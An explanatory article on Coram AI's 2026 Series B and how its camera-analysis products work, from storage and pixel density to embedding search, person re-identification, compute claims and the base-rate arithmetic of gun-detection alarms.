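# Coram's $35 million round and its AI agents for security cameras

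## How security cameras record, and what an AI agent adds

Coram AI is a California company whose software searches and analyses video from its customers' existing security cameras. On 11 June 2026 it announced a $35 million Series B, co-led by the venture funds Ansa Capital and Battery Ventures. A Series B is usually a young company's second large sale of shares to venture capital funds, bigger than the first, and most of the money goes into growth. Coram also promoted Deep Investigation, an AI agent that answers a plain-language question about an incident with a written report and supporting clips. Coram's co-founder Ashesh Jain (2026), in *We’ve Raised $35M to Build Autonomous Agents That Protect the Physical World*, claimed that work which used to take hours now takes minutes. A news report of the same day, The Next Web's *Coram raises $35M to turn security cameras into autonomous AI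 investigators*, treats Coram's headline numbers, such as "10x more effective", as projections and "not proof".

### From the camera to the overwritten disk

*Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for planning camera systems, divides a system into image capture, interconnection and image handling. A frame of video passes through them in that order.

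Recording starts in an IP camera, which sends its video over a computer network. The camera compresses the video and sends it to a recorder, a computer with large disks in the same building. Coram's recorder, Coram Point, also has NVIDIA chips for running AI. Coram's *Uplink internet bandwidth usage* recommends settings at which each camera sends Coram Point 2,048 kilobits per second, day and night, or about 22 gigabytes a day. Coram Point saves some space by storing standard definition when nothing moves and high definition when something does. If the standard-definition video runs at 512 kilobits per second, the rate Coram gives for live viewing, a day without movement takes 5.5 gigabytes. Twenty cameras would then fill between 10 and 40 terabytes in 90 days.

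Storage is limited, so the recorder overwrites the oldest video with new video. Coram keeps footage for 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the contract, and customers can archive important clips in the cloud or pay extra for a cloud backup. Storage inside the camera works the same way. When a camera from the manufacturer Verkada fills up, it deletes the oldest footage first, according to Verkada's *Where is recorded video stored*. If someone reports a theft 35 days after it happened, at a site with 30 days of storage and no backup, the video is gone and no software can search it. The same limit applies to Jain's promise that the agent goes through "months of video", since the shortest contract leaves one month on the appliance.

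If a bicycle disappears from a rack between 5 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, there are 63 hours of video to search. A guard with one good camera on the rack can jump to the middle, check whether the bicycle is still there, and keep halving the interval. A dozen looks narrow the time of the disappearance to a minute.

Events that leave no lasting change in the picture take longer to find. If someone slips through a locked door behind a colleague, a second later the door looks the same as before. The guard has to scrub, meaning drag through the recording at high speed and watch. Four cameras over that same weekend record 252 hours of video, which takes nearly 16 hours to watch even at 16 times normal speed. The guard may also need to match the video to the times in the access control records, which come from electronic locks and badge readers and show who opened which door and when. Jain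 gives no measurement to support "hours". Based on the arithmetic, that estimate is believable for the person at the door but much too high for the bicycle.

### Where the AI can run

Software can take over some of this watching inside the camera, on an on-site appliance, or in the cloud. Where it runs determines how much video has to cross the internet connection and how much computing power is available for each camera.

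A camera with its own AI chip analyses the picture before sending it, so the analysis adds very little traffic. Each new camera also adds a processor, but a small one, and owners whose cameras lack the chip have to replace them. Coram's sales pitch is that its AI runs on the appliance, so customers can keep their old cameras.

With an appliance, the full video travels only over the building's own network. Coram says each camera uses 30 kilobits per second of internet bandwidth while nobody is watching, 512 kilobits per second during a standard-definition live view, and 2,048 to 4,096 in high definition. A hundred unwatched cameras therefore need about 3 megabits per second. Computing power is the tighter limit, because all the cameras share one appliance. *Best Practices for Eagle Eye Gun Detection* (2025), from Eagle Eye Networks, which also sells camera software, describes a box that serves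 20 cameras but supports gun detection on only five of them.

In the cloud, a customer can rent as many processors as the job needs but must upload the video first. For cloud recording, Arcules' *Internet connection speed recommendations* gives 2.5 megabits per second of upload for each 1080p camera at 12 frames per second. A hundred such cameras need 250 megabits per second for as long as they record, compared with 3 for the idle appliance. NVIDIA also lists per-request pricing as a drawback of cloud video services, but it has an interest in the comparison because it sells chips for on-site machines.

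The number of cameras one box can handle depends heavily on the model it runs. A detector is a model that finds particular things, such as people, cars or guns, in each frame. In the tests reported in NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance*, one GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI models) kept up with 50 cameras using the lightest of three detectors, but only six using the heaviest. On a small module with 8 gigabytes of memory, even the lightest detector could not keep up with a single camera at 30 frames per second. NVIDIA suggests analysing every other frame or setting the camera to 15 frames per second.

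A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, puts a much heavier load on small machines. Given a clip from a loading dock and the question "Is anyone standing behind the forklift?", it outputs yes or no. NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* measures how many live cameras different machines can handle when the video is cut into ten-second pieces of 80 frames each and the model answers a yes-or-no question about every piece. One large GPU handled 51 cameras and another handled 33. Two compact machines, of the kind a company might install on site, handled two or three. When the model had to write a short caption for each piece instead, the large GPUs handled 33 and 18 cameras and the compact machines one each. Coram may use lighter models than NVIDIA's, but any appliance with a few dozen cameras and a modest chip can run a vision-language model on only some of its clips.

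### Detector, search and agent

NVIDIA's *Build a Video Search and Summarization (VSS) Agent*, a published design that other companies can build on, has separate workflows for alerts, search and summaries. Coram likewise sells alerts, plain-language search and Deep Investigation. Companies call all three AI, but the differences between them matter a lot when something goes wrong.

A detector that raises alerts applies a preset rule to live video, such as flagging a person in the yard after ten at night. The guard gets a message with a clip and decides what to do. Some systems add a vision-language model to confirm or reject each alert before it goes out. That model needs more computing power, but the load stays manageable because it runs only on clips the detector has already flagged. In a May 2026 test, NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Performance*, this combination took less than a second on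 average with 20 cameras on a workstation GPU, and with one camera on a compact DGX Spark machine.

A search finds clips in stored video, usually by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent images or phrases. Similar meanings get similar numbers, so the embedding of the phrase "red pickup at the gate" is close to that of a frame showing a red pickup at a gate and far from that of a frame showing an empty corridor. The software computes embeddings for the video ahead of time. When a guard searches for a phrase, the software computes the phrase's embedding and returns the clips whose embeddings are closest to it.

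Searching is fast because the software processes the video ahead of time. At the best captioning speed in NVIDIA's tests, about twelve ten-second clips per second, one GPU would need six hours to describe a month of video from a single camera, and 25 days for a hundred cameras. Comparing lists of numbers takes very little time by comparison. However, some clip is always the closest match. If nobody carried a ladder all month, a search for "man with a ladder" can still return a man with a broom, unless the software discards weak matches.

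An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps with software tools to reach a goal. In NVIDIA's design, the tools include embedding search, a vision-language model that answers questions about a clip, and access to incident records. To find out who removed a projector from a classroom, a guard using search would look for the projector, note the time, look for people in the corridor around then, and open the door records. An agent chooses those steps itself and finishes with a report.

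Agents and search overlap more than the product names suggest. NVIDIA describes a search that already splits a query into parts, merges the results and has a vision-language model check them. An agent also chooses the next step and writes a conclusion. The conclusion deserves the most suspicion, because a guard can dismiss a wrong clip at a glance but has no clip to check for a claim like "nobody else entered the room."

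### False alarms, misses and how to count them

A false alarm is an alert with no real event behind it, such as a gun alert for a student holding an umbrella. A miss is a real event that triggers no alert, such as a gun in view that the system doesn't report. False alarms lower precision, the percentage of reported events that are real, and misses lower recall, the percentage of real events that the system reports.

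In an invented example, 40 people enter a closed yard during a month and the software sends 50 alerts, 30 of which match a real person. The other 20 are false alarms, and the software misses ten people. Precision is 30 of 50 alerts, or 60%, and recall is 30 of 40 people, or 75%. Most detectors have a confidence threshold, and a stricter setting removes some false alarms but usually adds misses. A buyer can't work out precision or recall from a vendor's "accuracy" figure alone.

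Precision is easier to check, since the guard can open all 50 alerts and count the correct ones. To measure recall, somebody has to know about the ten people the software missed. That means staging test events or watching all the video, which customers rarely have reason to do.

The same definitions apply to a search, where we compare the clips it returned with the clips it should have returned. They also apply to an agent, which can fail at any of several searches in a row. If an agent has to find a van, then its driver on another camera, then the driver at a door, and each search independently succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time.

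### Pixels per foot

Some misses are settled before any AI runs, because the camera did not record enough detail. The usual measure is pixels per foot, the number of image pixels that cover one foot of the scene:

pixels per foot = horizontal pixels ÷ width of the scene in feet

Coram's *Understanding Pixels Per Foot (PPF) and Maximizing Detection Accuracy* recommends 50 to 70 pixels per foot or more for fine detail, including firearms, and links higher values to fewer missed detections and false alarms. A camera with 2,560 horizontal pixels provides 50 pixels per foot when the scene is 51.2 feet wide (2,560 ÷ 50), and 70 when it is about 37 feet wide. At 50 pixels per foot, a seven-inch pistol held side-on is about 29 pixels long.

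How far away that 51-foot scene lies depends on the lens:

distance = horizontal pixels ÷ (2 × pixels per foot × tan(half the angle of view))

Coram's example camera, with a wide lens covering 113 degrees, captures at least 50 pixels per foot only up to 17 feet away. A camera with the same horizontal resolution, zoomed in to 29.2 degrees, can do so up to 98 feet away, but it no longer covers the area to either side. Coram warns that poor light, awkward angles and obstructions can still spoil the result.

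The IEC standard uses pixels per metre, and Coram's recommended range converts to roughly 164 to 230. *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), from the camera manufacturer Axis, sets out the levels. At 125, a viewer can make out people and their movements but no characteristics. At 250, the viewer can tell what type of person it is, and at 500 can verify a known person. To reach 500, the 2,560-pixel camera would have to cover a scene less than 17 feet wide. Axis stresses that these levels are for human viewers and that other definitions apply to software, so they do not show that Coram's advice is wrong. However, the software may report a detail that a guard checking its work cannot confirm from the clip.

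Detail can also disappear after recording. NVIDIA's vision-language test used frames of 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking the whole 51-foot scene to that width leaves fewer than nine pixels per foot, which makes the pistol about five pixels long. If a detector flags the area containing the pistol, the system can preserve more detail by cropping the frame to that area and passing only the crop to the larger model.

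## 2021 to 2024: a recorder that searches video by description

Coram's founders worked on self-driving cars before security cameras, and in both fields software has to find people and vehicles in video. Ashesh Jain, the chief executive, and Peter Ondruska, the chief technology officer, met in the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft, according to AIM Research's *Every Camera Will Be as Intelligent as a Human*.

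### From Lyft to a camera company

Jain finished a doctorate in computer science at Cornell in 2016. The Org's career profile, *Ashesh Jain*, credits him with starting two research projects at Stanford, Brain4Cars and RoboBrain, and with a best student paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Brain4Cars used cameras pointed at the driver and the road to predict turns and lane changes a few seconds ahead. At Zoox, another self-driving company, Jain ran the team that combined data from different sensors and tracked objects in three dimensions. He then headed perception at Lyft, and later its whole autonomy programme.

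Ondruska has a doctorate in robotics from Oxford, where he worked on neural networks that keep tracking objects after something blocks the sensor's view. He sold an augmented reality startup to Lyft in 2018, according to Mosaic Ventures' *Why we invested in Coram.ai*. In July 2021 Woven Planet (2021), a Toyota subsidiary, announced that it had completed its purchase of Lyft's self-driving division. Ondruska led AI research there too, according to Business Insider's *Coram Raised $35 Million to Turn Security Cameras Into AI Detectives* (2026).

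Coram was most likely founded in 2022. Jain wrote in June 2026 that the company had started four years earlier, and Preqin's investment database entry, *Coram AI*, also gives 2022. BounceWatch's database entry, also titled *Coram AI*, gives both 2021 and 2022 and lists a $1 million seed round in November 2021. The conflicting dates may be explained by the founders' earlier work. According to Mosaic, they worked together on several ventures after leaving Lyft in 2021 and started on the Coram product only in the year Mosaic wrote about its investment, probably 2023. If BounceWatch is right about the 2021 round, it may have funded an earlier idea.

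Coram raised about $17 million in seed funding. Its stated total of $66 million, minus the two later rounds of $13.8 million and $35 million, leaves $17.2 million. BounceWatch lists two seed rounds totaling $16.5 million, of which $15.5 million came in August 2023 from investors including Mosaic and the venture fund 8VC. StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for Coram AI raising $14M in January 2025* puts the total after that round at $30 million, which implies about $16 million of seed money. YesPress' *Your cameras are already there. Now make them think* gives a seed round of only about $5.25 million, which is inconsistent with Coram's total.

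Ryu, Hoeksema and Mattei (2025), in *Video AI Enhancing Physical Security While Preserving Privacy*, stress that working on self-driving cars taught Coram's founders to combine sensor data and computer vision in real time. All three work for Battery Ventures, which was investing in Coram, but the experience plausibly carries over to buildings, because an appliance in a school cupboard has much the same job as a self-driving car's computer. The car's computer has to detect people at odd angles and in bad light, follow them behind parked vans, and fit in the boot.

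Other parts of the job differ from self-driving. A car maker chooses its cameras and knows where each one points, while Coram has to work with whatever cameras the customer installed years ago. A car's software can discard its data on a pedestrian once the car has passed, but a guard may want to find that person again on another camera, or three weeks later. Coram also can't list in advance everything a school might want to search for, whereas self-driving engineers can list most of the objects they care about.

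### Coram Point

Coram keeps a customer's existing mix of cameras and replaces the recorder. Coram Point works with any camera that follows ONVIF, an industry standard that lets cameras and recorders from different manufacturers work together. Under ONVIF, a recorder can find cameras by sending a message across the local network, and compatible cameras reply with their addresses. Coram says its appliance finds cameras automatically, without firewall changes, but does not explain how.

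Coram AI's *Coram Point Models* lists three versions:

| | CP-S-1 | CP-E-1 | CP-X-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera streams | up to 16 | up to 24 | up to 64 |
| Intel processor | Core i5-12600, 6 cores | Core i5-13600K, 14 cores | Xeon Gold 5420+, 28 cores |
| Memory | 16 GB | 16 GB | 64 GB |
| Video storage | up to 20 TB | up to 40 TB | RAID array, size not listed |
| Power | 150–200 W | 200–300 W | 500 W |

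The largest model spreads its recordings over several disks, so one disk can fail without any loss of video. It also has spare network cards and power supplies. A site with 100 cameras would need at least two appliances.

Coram says set-up takes less than ten minutes. A technology director who reviewed the product on G2, a software review site, reported connecting 25 cameras in 90 minutes while the old recording system kept running. That is still quick, and Coram's figure may cover only the appliance.

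Coram offers more than 90 days of storage on request, but the smaller two models have barely enough space for even 90. Sixteen cameras sharing 20 terabytes can keep 90 days of video only if each averages under 14 gigabytes a day. A camera records 22 gigabytes on a day of constant movement and 5.5 on a day with none, so there can be movement no more than about half the time. A school that empties at four o'clock should stay within that limit, but a hospital entrance might exceed it.

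The local disk also limits how far back customers can search. The optional cloud backup can keep video for up to a year, but customers can't view those recordings directly or search them with the AI, according to Coram. They have to ask Coram's support staff to retrieve the clips.

Coram also says that every model, including the smallest, supports every AI feature. But a box that supports a feature may run it on only some of its cameras, as Eagle Eye's does with gun detection.

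### From a typed phrase to a clip

Coram calls its plain-language search Discover. A guard types a phrase such as "man in long brown coat", narrows the results by camera, site or time, and clicks a thumbnail to play the clip. Coram has not published its method, and its *Introduction to Discover* explains only how to use the search. Mosaic wrote that Coram had built the search on CLIP, a free model from OpenAI, but Coram may have replaced it since.

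OpenAI trained CLIP in 2021 on 400 million captioned images from the internet. The model has two halves, one for images and one for text, and each outputs an embedding, which is a list of numbers. OpenAI adjusted both halves so that an image and its own caption got similar embeddings, while an image and another image's caption got different ones. As a result, a search can handle phrases that no engineer listed in advance.

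MathWorks' *Automatically Search and Label Video Frames Using VLMs* and a tutorial from the cloud company Vultr show how to build a CLIP search like Discover. The software first picks frames from the video. A fixed security camera hardly ever changes scene, so taking one frame a second, or one whenever something moves, makes more sense than detecting scene changes and keeping representative frames, as Vultr's tutorial does. A detector can then find the people and vehicles in each frame and crop the picture around them. CLIP turns each crop, and perhaps the whole frame too, into an embedding, which the software stores with the camera's name and the time.

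The text half of CLIP does the same with the guard's phrase, and the software usually compares the two by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

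Suppose embeddings had only three numbers, standing roughly for "person", "red" and "vehicle". (Real ones have hundreds, and no single number has such a neat meaning.) The phrase "person in red" becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0). Each list below has length 1 when treated as a vector, so the similarity between two lists is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

| Stored picture | Embedding | Similarity to "person in red" |
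|---|---|---|
| Woman in a red jacket | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| Red pickup | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | 0 + 0.64 + 0 = 0.64 |
| Man in a grey coat | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 + 0 + 0 = 0.60 |
| White van | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The woman correctly ranks first. If she were not in the footage, the red pickup would rank first, ahead of a person. A cut-off at 0.9 would return no results in that case. Discover probably has a similar cut-off, because Coram's help page advises users on what to do when a search finds no results.

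AIM Research writes that Coram's search "indexes every frame", but this is probably a journalist's shorthand for frequent sampling. At 15 frames a second from each of 24 cameras, the appliance would have to run 360 frames through the model every second, and nearly all of them would look like the frame before. Storage would not be the obstacle. An embedding of 512 numbers, the size that CLIP's smaller versions produce, takes about a kilobyte at two bytes per number, so indexing every frame for 90 days would take nearly 3 terabytes, which would fit on the CP-E-1's disks. Sampling one frame a second from each camera would produce about 2 million embeddings a day, or 190 gigabytes over 90 days, which is less than 1% of the disk space.

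Comparing a phrase with hundreds of millions of embeddings one by one would be slow, so vector databases group similar embeddings and check only the most promising groups. Mosaic says Coram trained a "clustering index" on about 10 million images from its customers, and that this makes the search better than plain CLIP. Mosaic doesn't specify whether that means faster or more accurate, and gives no measurement of either.

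### Searches that go wrong

Negation is the best-known weakness of this method. People write captions about what is in a picture and rarely about what is missing, so CLIP had little opportunity to learn what "without" means. The embedding of "worker without a helmet" is close to that of "worker with a helmet", so the search may return only workers who are wearing helmets. A safety manager looking for workers without helmets is better off searching for all workers and checking the results for bare heads.

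Small objects also get lost because many versions of CLIP shrink every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. That is half the width of the frames in NVIDIA's vision-language test, so the pistol in the 51-foot scene ends up less than three pixels long. Cropping a 300-pixel square around a six-foot person before shrinking the picture would leave the pistol about 22 pixels long. But that works only if the detector finds the person, and a bag left in a corner gets no crop unless the detector also looks for bags.

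Some actions can't be identified from a single frame. A man bending over a box with both hands on it could be picking it up or putting it down. TwelveLabs, which sells video search, dismisses the frame-by-frame approach as repeated image classification. One remedy is to embed clips instead. *SentrySearch*, an open-source tool for dashcam footage, cuts the video into 30-second clips that overlap by five seconds and makes one embedding from each. To limit processing, it also reduces the video to five frames a second and 480 lines, and the lower resolution leaves small objects with even fewer pixels.

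Ryu and colleagues, writing for Battery, say that a user can now ask for every time two people carried a box within ten feet of a forklift. A video AI model can accept that request, but with embeddings alone it would probably return images of people, boxes and forklifts, because comparing embeddings doesn't count people or measure distance. Answering properly requires a detector to count the people, some knowledge of the camera's position to judge distance, and several frames to tell whether the people are carrying the box or standing next to it. NVIDIA's *How to Combine Vision-Language Models with Vector Search for Video* proposes a partial fix, in which a vision-language model also writes a description of each event and the software stores it with the embedding.

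Business Insider describes a more impressive demonstration. When Ally Warson of the investment firm UP.Partners visited Coram's office, she asked the software, in French, for everyone who had come in that morning wearing white shoes with a blue stripe. It translated the request into English and showed pictures of her own group. Warson chose the question herself, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. But few people walk into a startup's office in one morning, and a search that ignored the stripe could have produced the same pictures. A harder test would have been to search footage of a school corridor and have someone count the matching shoes that the software missed.

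### Following one person from camera to camera

Once a guard has found the right person, the guard usually needs to know where that person went. Bell Labs' *Camera Re-ID* defines re-identification as linking pictures of the same person, from one camera or several, under a single identity. This is fairly easy within one camera's view because a person can't move far between two frames. Even there, the system can swap the identities of two people who cross paths, which the software consultancy Fora Soft calls an identity switch. Linking pictures from different cameras is harder because a person may disappear around a corner for 20 seconds, then reappear in different light and seen from behind.

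The usual method again compares embeddings, but they come from a model trained for a different purpose. CLIP learns to match pictures with words, so two men in dark suits should get similar numbers. A re-identification model has to give the two men different numbers, but give the same man similar numbers from the front and the back. Training it requires pictures of the same people from many cameras. NVIDIA says such data is scarce because one person or a small group has to review all the cameras' video to label everyone consistently. NVIDIA says its own design for shops and warehouses combines appearance with place and time. That helps rule out a match that would have required someone to cross a car park in two seconds.

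Coram's version is called Journey. In an early description, Coram AI said the software shows the five most likely matches from different cameras, and the user picks the real ones. Coram AI's *Journey Paths* describes the current steps. The user starts with any clip of a person, and the software gathers possible sightings from ten minutes before the clip to ten minutes after it and arranges them by camera. The user ticks the correct ones, and the software joins them into one video. Coram says this takes less than a minute in a shop with 40 cameras and cuts investigation time by up to 90%, but it doesn't describe a test for either claim.

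Having the user tick the correct clips keeps wrong matches out of the final video. In an invented example, 200 clips of people fall within the 20 minutes and six of them show the suspect. A model that recognises the suspect 90% of the time and wrongly matches other people 5% of the time would return five or six correct clips and about ten wrong ones. Fully automatic tracking would then place the suspect in several corridors at once, whereas a person can discard ten wrong clips in seconds. Meraki's *Vision Portal* describes a similar tool from Cisco, which also sorts the clips by how closely they resemble the chosen person.

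But the user can reject only the matches the software shows. A suspect who takes off a jacket in the toilets may disappear from the list, and one who stays there for half an hour falls outside the default time window, though the user can widen it. Uniforms make it hard for both the software and the user to tell people apart. In a warehouse where everyone wears the same orange vest, a guard may have to guess at the identity of a blurry figure seen from behind.

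Coram AI's *Journey Path* says the software compares clothing colour and gait (the way a person walks) instead of using face recognition. On the newer help page, Coram says the software does not rely "solely" on face recognition, which suggests that it now uses faces to some extent. Measuring gait would require several frames in a row, and Coram doesn't explain how the software does it.

### 3.5 teraflops per camera

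Indexing, tracking and alerts share the same chips' limited computing power, and Coram uses this as a sales argument. In a comparison of AI camera systems, it claims that the CP-E-1, with NVIDIA's A2000 GPUs, delivers more than 3.5 teraflops per camera, far more than the chips inside cameras from Verkada and Rhombus. A teraflop is a trillion calculations with decimal numbers per second. Coram calls computing power per camera the most appropriate measure of "intelligence per camera".

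With 24 cameras, 3.5 teraflops each makes 84 in total. A compatibility list from the computer maker C&T Solution gives the 12-gigabyte A2000 as having 3,328 cores. Each core can do two operations per clock cycle, so

teraflops = 3,328 × 2 × clock speed in gigahertz ÷ 1,000

The chip would have to run at 12.6 gigahertz to reach 84 teraflops. It runs at about 1.2 gigahertz, which gives 8 teraflops, or a third of a teraflop per camera. NVIDIA also lists 8 teraflops as the chip's speed for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

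AI models can use less precise numbers, and the A2000 has separate tensor cores for that. NVIDIA rates those cores at 63.9 teraflops, or 2.7 for each of 24 cameras, but that rating counts a shortcut that skips zeros and works only with models that engineers have prepared for it. Switching to 8-bit whole numbers doubles the speed and exceeds 3.5 trillion operations per second per camera, but those aren't floating-point operations. So with one A2000 and 24 cameras, Coram's claim does not hold at any floating-point precision for which NVIDIA publishes a speed.

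Coram's number could hold with fewer cameras or more cards. Dividing 63.9 by 18 cameras gives 3.55, which is suspiciously close to it. Coram also writes "GPUs", in the plural, and two cards would be enough for all 24 cameras if the zero-skipping shortcut applied. Two 70-watt cards and a 125-watt processor would fit within the CP-E-1's stated power use but leave little for the disks. Coram doesn't state the number of cards or the precision.

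Even if the number is right, it measures computing power, not accuracy. Computing power limits how large a model the appliance can run and how often. In NVIDIA's detector tests, the choice of model alone changed the number of cameras one GPU could handle about eightfold. An owner can use extra power for a larger model, more frames per second or sharper pictures, but none of these helps if the training images looked nothing like the customer's car park or if the lens is dirty. The model must also fit in the card's 12 gigabytes of memory to run properly, however many teraflops the card has.

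Coram claims that sending video to the cloud around the clock isn't feasible, and that cloud-based rivals therefore have to rely on the chip in the camera. But Arcules sells continuous cloud recording to customers with enough bandwidth.

The ability to share computing power among cameras is a better argument for the appliance than the average power per camera. When 23 cameras show empty rooms, the appliance can put nearly all its power into the one where something moved. A chip inside a camera can't use its spare capacity to process another camera's video. Upgrading is also simpler, since a customer who needs a faster chip in five years replaces one box instead of 24 cameras. To find out which system recognises more, a buyer would have to run both on the same footage and count the false alarms and misses, and Coram's comparison doesn't include such a count.

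## 2025: new funding and gun detection in schools

Coram raised $13.8 million in January 2025 in its Series A, the first round after its seed funding. The announcement most likely came out on 15 January, since its Business Wire number begins 20250115, and StartupIntros and YesPress also give January. Battery Ventures led the round, and two earlier investors, 8VC and Mosaic Ventures, invested again.

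Marcus Ryu, a Battery partner who had co-founded and run the software company Guidewire, joined Coram's board. He is also first author on the Battery article that praised the founders' self-driving background.

Coram said it would use the money to add product lines and expand its engineering and sales teams. The announcement also described "virtual security guards" that could interpret complex activities over long periods, similar to what Coram was promoting as Deep Investigation 17 months later. For schools, it gave the simpler example of an immediate alert when someone brandishes a gun.

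### Doors, panic buttons and visitors

By February 2026 Coram was selling access control and emergency management alongside video, and it also added visitor records. The wider range makes commercial sense because a school that already has Coram's recorder is easy to sell another subscription to. The products also supply facts that cameras can't. Video may show a man walking through a side door, while the door records show whose badge opened it and the visitor records show whether he signed in.

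Coram lets customers keep their existing cameras, and its access control also works with their existing badge readers if the readers use Wiegand or OSDP, two common ways for a reader to send a badge number to the equipment that unlocks the door. Customers can also set up lockdowns that lock a chosen group of doors at once.

Coram's emergency management tool is mainly a phone app. It comes with five types of emergency (evacuate, lockdown, secure, shelter and hold), and customers can add their own. Only users with an administrator's permission can report an emergency. The app then alerts the people chosen for that type, and responders share a chat and can open live video.

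Coram's *Emergency System Built for Schools* adds wireless panic buttons and a connection to 911 through RapidSOS, a company that passes data to emergency call centres. Schools can practise in a drill mode that labels every message as a drill and makes no 911 calls. Coram advertises a response time of under two seconds but does not say what that time measures.

A gun alert can trigger all of this. The detector's accuracy therefore matters more, because a false alert can now lock doors and bring police as well as waste a guard's time.

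### What the detector should catch

Coram sells gun detection as an extra licence for each camera. According to Coram's *Firearm Detection Licensing*, a customer who adds the feature gets one alert covering one camera by default and has to arrange any more. A school with 60 cameras and five licences therefore has no gun detection on 55 of them.

Coram's *Introduction to Firearm Detection* lists the appliances that support the feature, from a mini model for four cameras to one for 80. The list omits the 16-camera CP-S-1, although Coram claims elsewhere that every model supports every AI feature. One of the two pages is probably out of date, but a school with a CP-S-1 should ask Coram whether the appliance supports firearm detection before signing a contract.

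Coram designed the detector to send an alert for a drawn handgun and for any rifle or other long gun, holstered or not. It should ignore holstered handguns and harmless objects that look like guns. It can't detect a gun in a bag or under a coat, where a student bringing one to school would most likely keep it.

Ignoring holstered handguns makes sense in schools with armed officers, who would otherwise set off an alert every time they walked past a camera. But a student with a holstered pistol would probably not set off an alert either until he drew it, and the warning may then come only seconds before the first shot.

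One alert that Coram advertises seems to break the holster rule. *How Coral Academy Improved Campus Safety with Coram* (Waters, 2025) quotes the director of a group of seven Nevada campuses, who received a firearm alert with a short clip and saw that the armed person was a police officer. The director said staff could tell at once that it was "an officer's holster" and praised the system for working "exactly as it should". According to Coram's guide, the system shouldn't have sent an alert unless the officer was holding a gun or Coram introduced the rule later.

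The same alert can therefore count as a success or a false alarm, depending on who is counting. Any figure for precision, the share of alerts that are real, should come with a definition of "real". The director also complained that another company's system gave too many false alarms, even for perfume in a restroom. That system sounds like an air sensor, so the complaint is weak evidence of how Coram's cameras compare with other companies' cameras.

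### From the picture to the 911 call

Coram recommends a resolution of 50 pixels per foot for gun detection, which a 4K camera with a wide lens provides only within about 25 feet. Someone walking at four and a half feet per second crosses that distance in under six seconds. Coram suggests placing cameras within 15 to 20 feet of critical areas, which rules out many cameras that owners put up to watch a whole car park. Those cameras will connect to the appliance but won't give it enough detail.

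The appliance then runs the detector on site. Waters (2026) claims in *Omnilert vs ZeroEyes vs Coram*, a comparison written for Coram, that the detector analyses every frame. For a camera running at 15 frames per second, that would be about 1.3 million frames a day. The steps for customers in Coram's *Creating a Firearm Detection Alert* include drawing an area of interest on each camera's picture, setting the days and hours when the alert runs, and choosing who receives it. An alert that runs only during lessons would not cover evening football practice.

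Coram says the software checks several frames before it confirms an alert. This removes errors that last an instant, such as a phone that looks like a gun barrel in one blurred frame. If a harmless object set off the detector in one frame out of 100, and each frame were independent, it would do so three frames in a row only once in a million. The real improvement is much smaller, because a shiny bag in an awkward grip looks almost the same a fifteenth of a second later.

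If the appliance still finds a gun, it sends the event to the cloud, where several other AI models check it. Coram does not name the models or say how many have to agree. A second check can only remove alerts, so it will usually lower recall, the share of real guns that lead to an alert. If the appliance caught 95% of visible guns and the cloud confirmed 95% of those, about 90% would lead to an alert.

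The cloud check also makes the warning depend on the internet. Waters acknowledges that verification and alerts need a stable connection, and writes that footage goes to local disks when the site is offline. The appliance could presumably still detect a gun during an outage, but Coram describes no way for it to warn anyone.

When the cloud models agree, the chosen contacts get a phone notification, a text message and an email with the clip, the camera's location and what the software detected. On iPhones the notification can override silent mode. Coram promises the alert in under five seconds in *Add AI gun detection to your existing cameras* and within ten in *Life-Saving Weapon Detection*, but neither page describes a measurement.

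Customers who also pay for emergency management can link the alert to a lockdown, messages to all staff and a 911 call with live video. On the same product page, Coram writes that the clip lets staff "see what is happening before deciding what to do" and advertises "Automatic 911 Dispatch the moment a detection is confirmed". Coram describes the cloud models as confirming the detection, and its instructions for creating an alert don't include a step where someone has to approve it.

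Coram apparently lets each school decide whether a person must confirm an alert, and that choice probably matters more than any detail of the AI. A school can send the alert to a safety officer, who decides whether to lock the doors and call 911, or it can let the software start the response.

ZeroEyes, a rival that sells only gun detection, requires human review. Its software sends footage of every suspected gun to an operations centre staffed 24 hours a day, where trained reviewers check it before alerting the customer or the police. Omnilert, another rival, lets school officials check alerts themselves instead of using the company's reviewers, its chief executive told Education Week (2025).

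Human review adds time. GUNSweek's promotional article *How does real-time firearm detection using existing security cameras actually work?* presents Coram's independence from outside monitoring as a way to reduce this delay. Twenty seconds matter if a gunman is already in the corridor, but in nearly every other case they give someone time to notice that the supposed gun is a harmless object, such as an umbrella.

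Coram promises to "Eliminate false alarms" on one page and claims "near-zero alarm rates" on another (presumably meaning false alarms), but cites no test for either. GUNSweek reports a detection accuracy of over 95% for advanced systems in controlled tests, but names neither the systems nor the tests. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of Coram's gun detector.

### One real alarm in 2,000

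Even a very good detector will produce mostly false alarms if guns are rare enough. The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A school has 100 cameras, and each gives one false alarm every 1,000 days. A gun is visible to a camera once in 50 years, and the detector catches 90% of visible guns.

One false alarm per camera every 1,000 days is an impressive record, since a camera running at 15 frames per second records 1.3 billion frames in that time. At that rate, a school with 100 cameras gets a false alarm every ten days. Over 50 years, it can expect about 1,826 false alarms and 0.9 real ones.

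share of alarms that are real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms) = 0.9 ÷ 1,826.9

That is about one in 2,000. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Real alarms in 50 years | False alarms in 50 years | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1,826 | 1 in 2,030 |
| Detector catches every visible gun | 1 | 1,826 | 1 in 1,827 |
| A visible gun every 5 years | 9 | 1,826 | 1 in 204 |
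| False alarms ten times rarer | 0.9 | 183 | 1 in 204 |
| A reviewer rejects 99% of false alarms and 5% of real ones | 0.86 | 18 | 1 in 22 |

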